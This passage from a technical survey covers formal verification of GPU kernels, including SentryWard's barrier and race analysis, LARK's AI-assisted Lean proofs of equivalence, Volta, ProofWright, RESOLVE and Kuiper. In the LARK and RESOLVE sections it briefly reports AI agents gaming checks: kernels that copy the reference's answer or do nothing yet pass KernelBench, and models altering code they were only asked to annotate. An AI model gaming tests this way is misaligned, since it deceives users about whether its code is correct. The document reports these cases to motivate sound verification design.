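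SentryWard extends the method to these barriers. It first fixes the tensor shapes and launch dimensions. This limits what its result covers, but it lets SentryWard resolve every branch and unroll every loop, so that each thread becomes a finite list of instructions. SentryWard also splits each background operation into separate events. For a copy, the events are the thread issuing it, the accelerator moving the data, and the barrier's counter going down.

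SentryWard then simulates the GPU kernel once, in any valid order. If the simulation gets stuck, the kernel can deadlock. Otherwise, SentryWard records the phase of every barrier operation and builds a happens-before graph, in which an arrow from one event to another means the first must come before the second. Some arrows come from the program, since a copy can't finish before a thread issues it. The others come from the barriers. Every update in a phase has an arrow to the completion of that phase, which has an arrow to the end of each wait for that phase.

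So far the graph is a guess, because it comes from a single execution. Four checks determine whether it holds for all of them:

- Each barrier's initialization comes before its first use.
- All the updates in one phase come before all the updates in the next.
- Each wait begins at a time when it can refer to only one phase. This needs checking because a wait usually specifies only whether the phase number is odd or even.
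- No phase can complete before all its updates have happened.

To see why these checks cover every schedule, suppose a schedule has agreed with the simulation so far, and the next event is an update that the simulation assigned to phase 5. All of phase 4's updates come earlier in the graph, so phase 4 is over. Phase 5 can't be over, because this update hasn't happened yet. The update therefore belongs to phase 5 in this schedule too, and the same argument applies to the event after it.

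Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if any of the four checks fails, some schedule puts an operation in a different phase or misuses a barrier. So, unlike GPUVerify's analysis, this part of the analysis raises no false alarms within its model of the GPU.

The check for early completion is the hardest. SentryWard must verify that, of all the sets of updates that could have happened so far, only the full set brings both counters to zero. In the program with separate announcements, the first announcement and the end of the first copy are enough to do so. In the correct program, the smaller set that comes closest leaves the counters at 0 arrivals and 8,192 elements. The number of sets can grow exponentially, but SentryWard finds the lowest counters without listing them by solving a few minimum-cut problems. A minimum cut is the set of connections with the lowest total weight whose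 removal separates two points in a network, and fast, standard algorithms exist for finding it.

With the graph established, the race check looks for paths. Two conflicting accesses are safe if the graph has a path from one to the other. In the version with the forgotten wait, no path connects the tensor cores' write to the threads' read, so SentryWard reports a race. Buffer reuse works the same way. The second copy into A's buffer must come after the first multiplication has read it, and this path shows that it does:

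```
the tensor cores read the buffer
  → they arrive on the empty barrier
  → phase 0 of the empty barrier completes
  → the producer's second wait ends
  → the producer issues the next copy
  → the accelerator writes to the buffer
```

Memory that a GPU kernel allocates and frees while it runs needs a similar check. Every access must start after the allocation and finish before the kernel frees the memory.

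### 189 configurations

Wu and colleagues tested SentryWard on 189 configurations from 12 GPU libraries and compilers. A configuration is a GPU kernel with particular input shapes and launch dimensions. SentryWard verified 105 of them, in a median of 14.9 seconds each, and flagged possible errors in 64.

Seventeen of the other 20 have branches or loops that depend on the data, which SentryWard doesn't support. Two passed the checks on synchronization and memory, but SentryWard couldn't prove that they compute the same function as their references. Manual inspection showed that both give wrong answers on some permitted inputs. SentryWard ran out of time or memory on the remaining one.

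Of the 64 flagged configurations, 33 involve allocating and freeing memory, 18 have potential races, 8 have barriers that could themselves go wrong, and 5 contain operations that PTX leaves undefined. Some configurations share the same bug, so there are fewer than 64 distinct bugs.

Developers of CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM confirmed and fixed bugs that SentryWard found, and developers of Triton, TileLang and FlashAttention have confirmed others. The FlashMLA bug, which the library's own tests had missed, involves a small buffer that threads use to exchange values inside a loop. A barrier protects the buffer between passes of the loop, but nothing protected it when the code after the loop reused it. SentryWard also found bugs in older versions of PyTorch and TensorRT-LLM that their developers had already fixed independently.

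A flagged program may still give correct answers today. In one CUTLASS example, threads start reading from tensor memory, which holds the tensor cores' results on the chip, and then, without waiting for the reads to finish, signal that the memory can be freed. The fix adds the wait. It didn't change the code generated with CUDA 13.2, because the PTX program had been relying on a wait that the compiler happened to insert.

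The analysis can also show that a program has more synchronization than it needs. The researchers took 95 GPU kernels that passed and tried deleting barriers and waits one at a time, keeping each deletion if the kernel still passed. This removed 37.7% of the synchronization steps that the kernels execute. The 83 kernels that changed ran a median of only 1.0% faster, although one ran 15% faster. A cautious programmer would be unlikely to make such deletions without a proof, and each deletion is justified only for the configuration SentryWard checked.

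### When a write becomes visible

SentryWard assumes that a write is visible to all threads and hardware units as soon as it happens, which real GPUs don't guarantee. A memory model defines which values a read may return, and *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (2019) formalized PTX's rules. NVIDIA's *Atomics Application Binary Interface* cites this work as the proof that its translation of C++ atomic operations into PTX is correct.

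*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) illustrates the main rule with two threads and a location x that starts at 0. Thread 0 writes 1 to x, both threads pass a barrier, and thread 1 reads x. The write comes before thread 0's arrival at the barrier in program order, that arrival comes before thread 1's return from the barrier, and the return comes before the read. Links like these make up PTX's causality order. If a write precedes a read in this order, the read can't return an older value, so thread 1 must read 1. Without the barrier, thread 1 could read 0.

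In this example SentryWard's simpler assumption gives the same answer, but it can fail if the two accesses take different routes through the hardware. *Mixed-Proxy Extensions for the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Cooksey and Giroux, 2022) introduced proxies for this, which are labels for the route an access takes. Ordinary loads and stores have one label and the accelerator's copies have another.

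Suppose the threads of a block use ordinary stores to write a tile of results to shared memory. After a barrier, one of the threads has the accelerator copy the tile to global memory. The barrier puts the stores before the copy, but PTX doesn't guarantee that the accelerator will read the stored values unless the program also has a proxy fence, an instruction that orders accesses across the two routes. SentryWard doesn't check fences, so it could accept a program that lacks one. Under a special PTX rule for copies in the other direction, a thread can safely read the copied data once its wait on an asynchronous barrier has confirmed that the copy is complete.

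### Communication within a warp

The threads of a warp can also exchange values directly through a shuffle, in which each thread passes a number from one of its registers to another thread. A shuffle doesn't order accesses to memory, but programmers often treat it as a barrier because a thread can't receive a value before another thread has supplied it.

FlashInfer had a bug of this kind. Each thread in a warp read a partial sum from shared memory, and the threads added these sums with shuffles. Every thread then wrote the total to slot 0, which thread 0 had read at the start. PTX doesn't guarantee that this read happens before the other threads' writes, even though the total depends on the value read, so SentryWard reported a race. In the corrected version, only thread 0 writes the total.

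The rules for warps were partly unwritten until *WarpDRF* (Chen, Cogumbreiro and colleagues, 2026) set out two conditions. Conflicting memory accesses must be ordered, and every warp operation must have an unambiguous set of participating threads. The first condition depends on the second, because a warp barrier orders memory accesses only for the threads that take part in it. The researchers proved that a GPU kernel that meets both conditions gives the same results as a simple reference model, provided the hardware follows certain rules about when warp operations may proceed. They checked the central theorem, which covers a single warp, with the proof assistant Rocq.

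Tests on 16 combinations of device and programming interface also compared the behavior of real systems with the model's predictions. When all the threads of a warp took part in every warp operation, all 16 matched the model in 10,000 tests. When the tests also allowed operations after a branch that only some threads had taken, the two CUDA systems each deviated from the model in 747 of 10,000 tests. Using the whole warp was therefore the only rule that proved reliable in CUDA, but the evidence for it comes from testing, and NVIDIA's documentation doesn't guarantee it.

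Chen and colleagues then examined the 95 GPU kernels that use warp operations in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. Their checker passed 65 automatically. They inspected the other 30 by hand and concluded that 12 were safe and 18 had bugs, though 12 of those 18 fail only if the data contains a NaN. One bug was another shuffle between a write to shared memory and a read from it, and llama.cpp's developers fixed it by adding a warp barrier. WarpDRF doesn't cover asynchronous copies, so it complements SentryWard's analysis but can't replace it.

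### What a certificate would contain

SentryWard's synchronization check returns either the happens-before graph or an explanation of what failed. Wu and colleagues don't describe a separate proof checker, so a code consumer would have to trust SentryWard or run it again. But most of what SentryWard finds would be easy to check, and a certificate could look like this:

| What the producer claims | What the certificate contains | What the proof checker does |
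|---|---|---|
| the GPU kernel can finish | one complete execution | replays it, updating the counters |
| each barrier operation always has the same phase | the phases, and paths in the graph | confirms that each arrow exists |
| no phase completes early | flows through the minimum-cut networks | checks the capacities and adds up |
| conflicting accesses are ordered | a path for each pair | confirms that each arrow exists |

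The third row works because the flow through a network can never exceed the capacity of a cut. If the producer supplies a flow, no cut can have a capacity smaller than that flow, so the proof checker doesn't have to search for one. Minimum-cut algorithms usually find such a flow anyway. When two accesses don't conflict because their addresses differ, the proof checker can often confirm this by comparing two constants. If the addresses depend on data, the certificate would need a solver's proof, like those that BCF uses in Linux.

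The consumer would have to work out the events and memory accesses from the PTX itself, for the same reason that Necula and Lee's consumer ran its own verification-condition generator. Otherwise a producer could leave out an access that races. The consumer would also have to trust the theorem that the four checks cover every schedule, which Wu and colleagues proved on paper. SentryWard saves a great deal of work by grouping threads that do the same thing. A certificate that listed every thread's events would be much longer than one that used these groups, but the proof checker would have to be more complicated to handle them.

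Some tools take a different approach and already produce machine-checkable proofs about synchronization. Koska and colleagues defined the PTX memory model in Lean, including proxies and asynchronous barriers, and proved several GPU kernels correct. One is a matrix multiplication for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in which the accelerator fills two buffers in turn. Lean can recheck the proof, which covers any number of pieces from two upward. This proof is probably the closest thing so far to a certificate for asynchronous barriers.

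The proof is also very long, at 16,973 lines for 98 instructions. The researchers wrote the GPU kernel by hand and kept it simple. They proved that every execution that finishes gives the right answer and that at least one finishes, but they didn't rule out deadlock under other schedules. They also assumed that the kernel never does anything PTX leaves undefined, such as reading a four-byte number from a misaligned address. A consumer with a safety policy would want proofs that the kernel never deadlocks and never does anything undefined. The model doesn't yet include the tensor-core instructions of the newer Blackwell GPUs, and 121 of SentryWard's 189 configurations use those instructions.

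Zhang and colleagues explain that LARK includes a race check, verified by Lean, before it proves what the GPU kernel computes. TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, comes closer to combining SentryWard's graph with Lean's proofs. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that TensorLean builds a happens-before graph covering all threads and loop iterations, and uses it to prove that the GPU kernel has no races and terminates. TensorLean found a race in FlashAttention-4 that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs.

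TensorLean completes its proofs with Lean and two solvers, Z3 and cvc5. The solvers become part of the trusted computing base unless they supply proofs that a small program can check.

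## Proving that a GPU kernel computes the intended function

A GPU kernel can have perfect synchronization and still give wrong answers. An equivalence proof rules this out by relating the code to a reference, usually a PyTorch program. For the addition of two 1,000-element vectors, the theorem would be:

```
Take any real vectors a and b, and any starting state of the GPU in which
  the memory at A holds a and the memory at B holds b,
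  the vectors at A, B and C share no memory, and
  the launch has 4 blocks of 256 threads.
Then every schedule finishes without a fault, all schedules end in the same state,
and in that state C[i] = a[i] + b[i] for every i from 0 to 999.
```

Because the theorem covers "any starting state", including those where C already contains arbitrary numbers, it excludes several kinds of incorrect code that can pass a test. Code that adds a[i] + b[i] to whatever C holds would pass a test that clears C first, but it doesn't satisfy the theorem. Neither does code that copies an answer the reference program left in memory, which Chatterjee and colleagues list as a common way for AI agents to cheat. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) reports two AI-generated GPU kernels that did nothing and had passed KernelBench's tests. The theorem can't be proved for an empty kernel, because it leaves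 C unchanged.

### How LARK builds a proof

LARK, which Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2026, proves theorems of this form in Lean. It takes a GPU kernel, a PyTorch reference and a signature that lists the kernel's arguments with their shapes and memory layouts. AI agents write the hard parts of the proof, but fixed code generates the theorem's statement from the signature, because an agent that could choose the statement might prove something easier. Another team has seen language models change a program that they were asked only to annotate for verification.

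The machine model covers a whole launch, with every thread's registers and position in the code, each block's shared memory, and global memory. Every register and memory cell holds a typed value or is undefined. Floating-point values are either exact real numbers or minus infinity, which programs use as the starting value of a running maximum. The model stops with a fault if a thread reads an undefined value, divides by zero, makes a misaligned vector access or exceeds a step limit. As with Necula and Lee's abstract machine, code that can get stuck has no proof.

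A table defines what each instruction does, and a test program compares every definition with a real GPU's results on random operands. These tests caught at least one mistake, which was that PTX's approximate base-two exponential had been defined as e^x instead of 2^x.

A fixed translator then turns the GPU kernel's text into data that Lean can reason about. Zhang and colleagues check the translation with a second program, rather than proving the translator correct. The second program turns the data back into text, which must match the original byte for byte. This leaves less code to trust, since for PTX the second program has 320 lines and the part of the translator that reads the text has 1,405.

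The translator refuses any GPU kernel with a feature that the model doesn't cover, including:

- the accelerator's copies, asynchronous barriers and other background operations
- atomic operations
- operations in which only part of a warp takes part
- bfloat16 and 8-bit numbers
- integer wraparound
- blocks with more than one dimension

LARK therefore can't handle the overlapping copies and multiplications that SentryWard was built to check. Avoiding these features also affects speed. The batched matrix multiplication in LARK's tests takes 1.3 times as long in PTX as it does in NVIDIA's library, which uses them.

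#### From one order to all orders

LARK first proves that the GPU kernel has no races. For each stretch of code between barriers, the translator works out formulas for the locations each thread reads and writes, then generates a proof that no two threads conflict. Lean checks this proof. If an address is too complicated for the translator, an agent tries to write the proof instead.

As in GPUVerify's analysis, LARK can then reason about a single order, in which each thread runs to the next barrier before the next thread starts. Lean doesn't check the step from this order to all the others. Zhang and colleagues justify that step with published theorems that go back to Richard Lipton's work in 1975.

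#### A loop that the proof can use

A matrix multiplication might compute each entry of its result as a sum of 256 products, 16 at a time. In PTX, this is a long list of instructions with a jump back to an earlier line. Nothing in the list identifies a pass through the loop, so a proof has no explicit loop structure to use.

An agent rewrites the list as a structured program with ordinary loops, which Zhang and colleagues call a segment-level model. Here the main loop runs 16 times. The agent must prove that the structured program does exactly what the original instructions do from every permitted starting state. If the rewrite is wrong, the proof fails. In two test runs, the proof exposed a bug in a rewrite by GPT-6 Luna.

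The last proof relates the structured program to the PyTorch reference. For the matrix multiplication, the agent can use a loop invariant, as the producer did in Necula's list example. After j passes, the running total for row r and column c is:

```
A[r][0]·B[0][c] + A[r][1]·B[1][c] + ... + A[r][16j − 1]·B[16j − 1][c]
```

Before the first pass, j is 0, so the sum is empty and the total is zero. Each pass adds the next 16 products. After 16 passes, the total is the sum of all 256 products, which is how the reference defines that entry.

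Whenever Lean finds an error, the agent gets the error message and tries again. LARK accepts a proof only if it has no gaps and uses only Lean's standard axioms. A separate theorem, proved once, shows that every signature and input has a starting state that satisfies the premise, so the result can't be true just because its conditions can never be met.

The intermediate rewrite takes work, but it can save more work than it adds. For FlashAttention, a fused version of a language model's attention step, Claude Opus 5.5 used 29% more input tokens when it had to prove the original instructions correct directly. For two shorter GPU kernels, the direct proof took fewer tokens.

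### What the consumer receives

Each successful run exports a self-contained Lean project. It contains the machine model, the GPU kernel as data, the signature, the step limits, the race proofs, the agents' two proofs and the final theorem. Anyone can re-check the project with the public Lean tools and Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, without LARK, an AI model or a GPU.

This is close to what PCC requires, but as in Necula and Lee's scheme, the consumer can't rely on the producer to state what is being proved. It would need its own copy of the model and the signature, and would have to translate the PTX it is about to run and confirm that the theorem is about that PTX. It should also build the project in isolation, because a Lean project can run code during the build.

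The consumer would also have to trust the instruction definitions, the program that turns data back into text, and the Lean version of the PyTorch reference. AI agents help write this Lean version, and a program tests it against PyTorch on random inputs. An error in the Lean version could lead LARK to certify the wrong function, since the rest of the proof would still be valid.

### A write past the end of the output

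Suppose thread 0 finishes its addition and then stores a zero in C[1000], just past the end of the output vector. On a real GPU, this could corrupt another tensor. In LARK's model, memory is unbounded, and the theorem covers only the declared output, C[0] to C[999]. Those values are all correct, so the theorem still holds, even if the vector at A begins right after C. In that case the zero overwrites A[0], but only thread 0 reads A[0], and it has already done so.

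LARK can catch some stray reads, because the location might be undefined, but not a write like this one. This is a serious gap for PCC, because a producer could satisfy the equivalence theorem with code that damages other data.

The gap looks fixable. LARK's rule for a store already requires an aligned, non-negative address. A PCC version could also require the predicate wr to hold for that address and treat any other store as a fault. The race proof already describes where each thread writes, so the bounds proof could reuse some of that work.

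### What the agents managed to prove

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark with 12 tasks that involve a single operation, such as softmax, and 5 that fuse several, such as FlashAttention. They fixed the tensor shapes, generated one GPU kernel for each task and language, and gave every model the same code to verify. These are the results for PTX:

| Model | Tasks | Proved | Input tokens per proof (millions) | Output tokens per proof (millions) |
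|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | single operations | 10 of 12 | 315 | 8.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | single operations | 7 of 12 | 715 | 10.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | single operations | 3 of 12 | 446 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | single operations | 3 of 12 | 148 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | fused operations | 5 of 5 | 107 | 1.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | fused operations | 1 of 5 | 72 | 2.7 |

The averages leave out failed attempts. With those included, GLM 5.3 cost about $73 for each single operation it proved in PTX or CUDA. DeepSeek's figure is low because it proved only the three easiest tasks, in which each output depends on a single input. Most of the tokens are input because the system resends the whole conversation to the agent at every turn. For each model, token use grew roughly in proportion to program length.

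No model proved that the PTX versions of batched matrix multiplication and depthwise convolution were correct, though the analysis found nothing wrong with the code. Both use four warps that each run a long chain of tensor-core steps, and every model ran out of attempts or money while trying to extend the proof across those steps. GLM 5.3 did prove a batched multiplication correct in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, where each block had only one group of threads.

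LARK also rejected all 42 GPU kernels that the researchers had deliberately broken, each by changing one thing in verified code, such as an operator, an address, a loop bound or a barrier. A system that rejected every kernel would score just as well, so this result is meaningful only alongside the successful proofs. Early checks or the race proof exposed 21 of the faults, and Lean rejected the theorem's statement for 3 more. For the other 18, an AI analyst concluded that the code computed a different function, and a second analyst agreed. These analysts can be wrong, but their mistakes can only end an attempt early, because LARK never accepts a kernel without a proof.

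#### Ten GPU kernels from real libraries

LARK then verified nine of ten GPU kernels taken from libraries such as vLLM and FlashInfer, which run language models. All ten differed from the code that the libraries ship. Most of the edits only changed the code's form, for instance by putting one operation on each line. But nine of the ten kernels also had edits that could change what the code does, such as replacing a 64-bit index with a 32-bit one.

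Some of these edits removed a large part of the problem. For example, one kernel from vLLM multiplies by weights compressed to 4 bits, but the adapted version uses 16-bit weights and leaves out the decompression. The proof is about the adapted version, so it wouldn't justify running the original. Only one of the nine, a fused addition and normalization from SGLang, needed no edits that changed its behavior.

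LARK rejected the tenth, a softmax from llm.c, a simple program for training language models. In its last pass over a row, a thread whose position is past the end of the row reads the row's last element instead and ignores the value. Another thread may be writing that element at the same time. GLM 5.3 found a case in which threads 0 and 80 both access element 50,256.

The race is harmless on the shapes tested, because the program never uses the value. LARK still rejects the program, because its reasoning about one order of execution is valid only if there are no races. A one-line fix makes each thread check that it is inside the row before it reads. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved the corrected version equivalent to its reference.

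### Volta compares two GPU kernels

The reference can also be a simpler GPU kernel rather than a PyTorch program. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, which runs the optimized and simpler kernels on symbols instead of numbers and checks whether the resulting formulas are equal.

Take a softmax of two inputs, x and y. The simple version computes the first output as

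```
e^x / (e^x + e^y)
```

FlashAttention's version reads the inputs one at a time and subtracts the largest so far, to keep the exponentials small. With M as the larger of x and y, it computes

```
e^(x − M) / (e^(x − M) + e^(y − M))
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first. Volta makes such comparisons automatically by rewriting both formulas in a standard form. Driscoll and colleagues proved that equality is decidable for sums of terms that are each a polynomial times the exponential of a polynomial. Volta also handles maximums and minimums, though the proof doesn't cover them.

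Volta runs the threads in a single order. The main lemma behind this shortcut, which the researchers checked in the proof assistant Agda, is that different orders give the same result unless there is a race or a deadlock. Volta reports both. The researchers tested it on a well-known NVIDIA tutorial that sums an array in seven increasingly fast ways. Volta proved that the second, third and fourth versions match the first. It rejected the last three for races because they rely on the threads of a warp running in lockstep, a technique NVIDIA has since deprecated.

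Volta needs no hints or proofs from the producer, and it checked the formulas in under three minutes on every benchmark. However, it works only with fixed tensor shapes, can't handle branches that depend on the data, and doesn't support square roots, which normalization layers use.

A more serious problem for PCC is that Volta compares only block 0 of each GPU kernel and assumes that the other blocks behave alike. In the vector addition, block 0 handles elements 0 to 255, so Volta wouldn't detect a missing guard that matters only in block 3. A hostile producer could write code that behaves correctly in block 0 and arbitrarily elsewhere. Volta could check more blocks, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that this could take too much computation for very large models.

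### ProofWright and the language model's annotations

ProofWright checks safety first, which takes about three minutes per GPU kernel on average. It failed on 26 of the 100 GPU kernels from KernelBench's first level, mostly for reasons other than bugs in the code. In 17 cases the solver behind the verifier was unstable, so a tiny change to a formula could decide whether it found a proof. In the other 9, the AI agent couldn't work out suitable permissions.

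Chatterjee and colleagues also proved equivalence for 14 of the 74 that passed. In all 14, each thread computes one output element, as in the vector addition. A fixed tool translates the PyTorch program into a definition in the proof assistant Rocq. A language model then writes a second definition, meant to describe the GPU kernel, and proves the two equal. The model turns the result into an annotation on the code, and VerCors checks the code against it.

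No proof covers the step from the Rocq definition to the annotation, so the researchers compared the two by hand. In their example, the agent proves that ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, equals (x + |x|) / 2. The printed code omits the parentheses and computes x + |x| / 2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x = 2. The annotation has the same mistake, so it agrees with the code. This may only be a misprint, but the unproved step could let this kind of error through.

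The agent also needed a lot of teaching. It verified no GPU kernels without a long guide to VerCors. Adding a few examples raised that to 13, and it verified 74 once it had also built up its own notes on what worked. A year later, the two models in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* each proved safety on 23 of 30 problems with only brief advice about VerCors. The problems differed between the papers, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

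### RESOLVE links its proofs with tests

RESOLVE can handle GPU kernels that the other systems refuse, because it doesn't try to model every instruction. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the GPU kernel repeatedly on the same inputs, delaying some memory accesses to expose races. The results must match to the last bit.
2. An agent rewrites both the GPU kernel and its reference with as little concurrency as possible. Each rewrite must match its original to the last bit in tests.
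3. An agent translates both rewrites into Kuiper, a language for verified GPU programs, and tests them in the same way.
4. An agent proves that the two Kuiper programs compute the same function in exact arithmetic.

Only the fourth step is a proof. The tests in between let Vedadi Gargary and colleagues handle code that uses asynchronous copies and recent tensor-core instructions. They validated three versions of a fused layer from a language model, written in CUTLASS, Triton and Gluon. The Triton and Gluon versions gave identical results, so only one of them needed a proof.

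Of 14 KernelBench programs that went through all four steps, 11 passed. Of the other three, two used instructions that Kuiper doesn't support, and the third, a sigmoid, approximated the exponential with a Taylor series. RESOLVE can't assess such an approximation because it is a different function in exact arithmetic. The median program took about 2 hours 23 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens.

The tests for races caught 92 of 143 planted synchronization faults. Of the 51 misses, 28 never changed the output and 3 were in code that never runs. The remaining 20 were conflicts within a single warp, where the tool can't insert a useful delay.

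A hostile producer could defeat the method more easily by writing a GPU kernel that gives a wrong answer for just one secret input, which random tests would almost certainly miss. RESOLVE is therefore a good way to check the work of an AI agent that makes unintentional mistakes, but its test results couldn't serve as a certificate in PCC.

| System | What it proves | What it assumes or only tests about each GPU kernel |
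|---|---|---|
| LARK | equivalence, no races, termination | that writes stay inside the host's allocations |
| Volta | equivalence, no races or deadlocks in block 0 | that the other blocks behave like block 0 |
| ProofWright | memory safety and no races; equivalence for simple cases | that the language model's annotation states the intended function |
| RESOLVE | equivalence of two simplified programs | that the simplified programs match the originals |

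### Equal in exact arithmetic, different on a GPU

All four systems reason about equivalence in exact arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so near 100 million the available numbers are 8 apart. The sum 100,000,001 isn't one of them, and it rounds to 100,000,000. The order of operations then changes the answer:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  100,000,000 − 100,000,000  =  0
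(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  0 + 1                      =  1
```

Both answers would be 1 in exact arithmetic, so an equivalence proof would accept either program as a replacement for the other.

Ignoring rounding is reasonable because fast GPU kernels split a sum among many threads, which changes the order of the additions and usually the last few bits of the result. Driscoll and colleagues expect that a checker based on floating-point arithmetic would reject many well-optimized programs.

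But a proof in exact arithmetic can also justify a change that makes a program much worse. If a softmax input is 89, e^89 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number and becomes infinity. The simple version then divides infinity by infinity and returns a NaN, while FlashAttention's version returns a sensible answer. Volta's proof that the two are equivalent would justify replacing FlashAttention's version with the simple one. Smaller values can overflow in the 16-bit tensors in LARK's tasks, because the largest 16-bit value is 65,504. In LARK's model 300 × 300 is 90,000, but a 16-bit multiplication returns infinity. Zhang and colleagues rely on a numerical test to catch such errors, and they report it separately from the theorem.

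#### The same rounding errors as the reference

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, from October 2026, keeps 32-bit arithmetic in the theorem. It proves that the GPU kernel returns exactly the same 32-bit number as the reference, and therefore makes the same rounding errors, but not that those errors are small. If the reference returns 0 for the calculation above, the kernel must return 0 too.

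This is strict enough to find differences that would not appear in exact arithmetic. Floating point has a negative zero, which the reference ReLU turns into positive zero. Claude Opus 5 wrote a version that returned negative zero unchanged, and the proof failed until the model fixed the code. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a softmax with CUDA's fmaxf function, which ignores a NaN if the other value is a number. The reference passes the NaN on, so the proof failed in all five attempts.

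Lean has no precise model of how a GPU computes functions such as the exponential, so the theorem treats the exponential as an unknown function that both programs share. This works for a sigmoid if both programs apply the exponential to the same number and then do the same arithmetic. It also correctly rejects a program that uses CUDA's faster, less accurate exponential. But the result holds on real hardware only if both programs use the same implementation of the exponential, which may not be true if the reference runs on a CPU.

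The theorem also fixes the order in which a matrix multiplication adds its products. PyTorch's libraries may use a different order, so matching the formal reference doesn't guarantee matching PyTorch's output bit for bit. A GPU kernel that splits the sum among threads for speed would generally fail to match the reference, though the project didn't aim to produce fast code.

Claude Opus 5 proved both equivalence and safety on 22 of the 30 problems, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 11. The equivalence proofs assume that the solver's answers are correct. They also rely on a sequential translation that is valid only if the GPU kernel has no races.

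#### Limiting the error instead

For fast code, a more useful theorem would let the two outputs differ but limit by how much. Such limits exist for simple calculations. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic without overflow, a standard result limits the error to roughly

```
(n − 1) × 2^−24 × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values)
```

whatever order the program adds them in. For 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, the limit is about 24, which allows both 0 and 1. For three numbers close to 1, it is less than a millionth.

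None of these systems proves a limit of this kind for a GPU kernel. With such a limit, RESOLVE might have been able to accept the sigmoid that used a Taylor series. The consumer would then have to specify in its policy how much error it will accept.

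## GPU languages and compilers that build the proof with the code

LARK's agents had to rebuild a matrix multiplication's loop from a flat list of PTX instructions before they could prove anything about it. The programmer knew what the loop's running total meant and why its indices stayed in bounds, but the PTX doesn't record this. The alternative is to write the kernel in a language that lets the programmer state such facts and checks them before compiling, much as certifying compilers did with the types of CPU programs.

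Kuiper, the language in which RESOLVE writes its proofs, takes this approach. It is a library inside F\*, a programming language with dependent types (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, *Kuiper*, 2026). A dependent type can refer to a value, so it can require a thread number to be smaller than the number of threads in the launch, where an ordinary type would only require an integer. A matrix's type can include its dimensions and memory layout. F\* turns these requirements into formulas, passes them to the solver Z3, and rejects the program if Z3 can't prove them all.

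### Permission to use memory

Kuiper uses separation logic to keep threads from interfering with each other. This logic treats access to memory as something a thread owns. The statement x ↦ 5 means that the current thread owns location x and that x contains 5. A star joins permissions for separate pieces of memory, as in x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 10. The star is stricter than "and", because x ↦ 5 ∗ x ↦ 5 can never be true. If two threads start with permissions joined by a star, neither can touch the other's memory, so a proof can deal with each thread separately. Threads that only read can share a location by splitting its permission into fractions, as in VerCors.

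Suppose four threads store the numbers 5, 6, 7 and 8 in a shared array s and then read the array backwards. At the start, the proof splits the permission to write s into four parts, one for each thread. The barrier between the writes and the reads redistributes them:

| Thread | Owns just before the barrier | Owns just after the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s[0] ↦ 5 | s[3] ↦ 8 |
| 1 | s[1] ↦ 6 | s[2] ↦ 7 |
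| 2 | s[2] ↦ 7 | s[1] ↦ 6 |
| 3 | s[3] ↦ 8 | s[0] ↦ 5 |

Kuiper's barrier rule requires a proof that the combined permissions the threads give up can be turned into the ones they receive. Here the two columns contain the same four permissions in a different order. Without the barrier, thread 0 would still own only s[0], and Kuiper would reject the thread's attempt to read s[3]. If the programmer's indices let threads 0 and 1 both write s[3], the right column would contain two full permissions for one location, and the proof would fail. If every thread needs to read the whole array, the barrier can instead give each thread a quarter of the permission for each element.

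### From one thread to the whole launch

In Kuiper's simplest matrix multiplication, each thread computes one entry of C = A × B. The thread's contract gives it a fraction of the permissions for A and B and full permission for its own entry of C. When the thread finishes, that entry must equal the product of the corresponding row of A and column of B. The programmer also writes the loop invariant, which is much like the one in LARK's proof.

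The contract covers one thread, but a caller wants to know about the whole matrix. The programmer therefore also supplies a proof step that splits the permissions for the three matrices among the threads before the launch, and another that joins them afterwards. Together with the thread's contract, these steps prove that C contains A × B after the launch.

This proof covers the host program's side of the launch, which most tools that examine a finished GPU kernel leave out. Kuiper labels each permission with a location. The host program can hold the permission "on GPU 0, A contains these values" and pass it to a launch, but can't use it to read A from the CPU. Permissions for shared memory never leave their thread block. Kuiper also calculates how many bytes of shared memory to request, so the launch can't reserve too little.

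A single Kuiper proof can cover many versions of a program. It can leave the matrix sizes, number type, layout and tile sizes open, subject to conditions such as one size dividing another, whereas LARK and Volta fix the tensor shapes. Reusing a proof this way helps with tuning, because programmers usually find the best tile sizes by trying many. Martínez and colleagues tried 716 settings of a matrix multiplication that uses tensor cores, without needing a new proof for any of them. The fastest was nearly twice as fast as the median.

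### What Kuiper's theorems cover

Kuiper proves that a program accesses only memory it owns, has no data races, and gives the right result if it finishes. It doesn't prove that the program finishes, so a consumer would need a separate proof of termination.

Kuiper also misses some errors in the use of barriers. CUDA requires all the threads of a block to reach the same barrier instruction. If some threads take one branch of an "if" and the rest take the other, and each branch contains its own barrier, the program is invalid even though every thread passes one barrier. Kuiper misses this error because it checks that the threads agree on the number of barriers, not that they reach the same one. Nor does it check that all 32 threads of a warp take part in a tensor-core operation. Cooperation within a warp is common in fast code. Chen and colleagues found warp operations in 6,061 of the 27,383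 functions they disassembled from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for linear algebra.

For floating-point programs, Kuiper's theorems use a relation written ≈ between machine numbers and real numbers. Its rules include:

```
0 ≈ 0 and 1 ≈ 1
if x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then x + y ≈ r + s and x · y ≈ r · s
```

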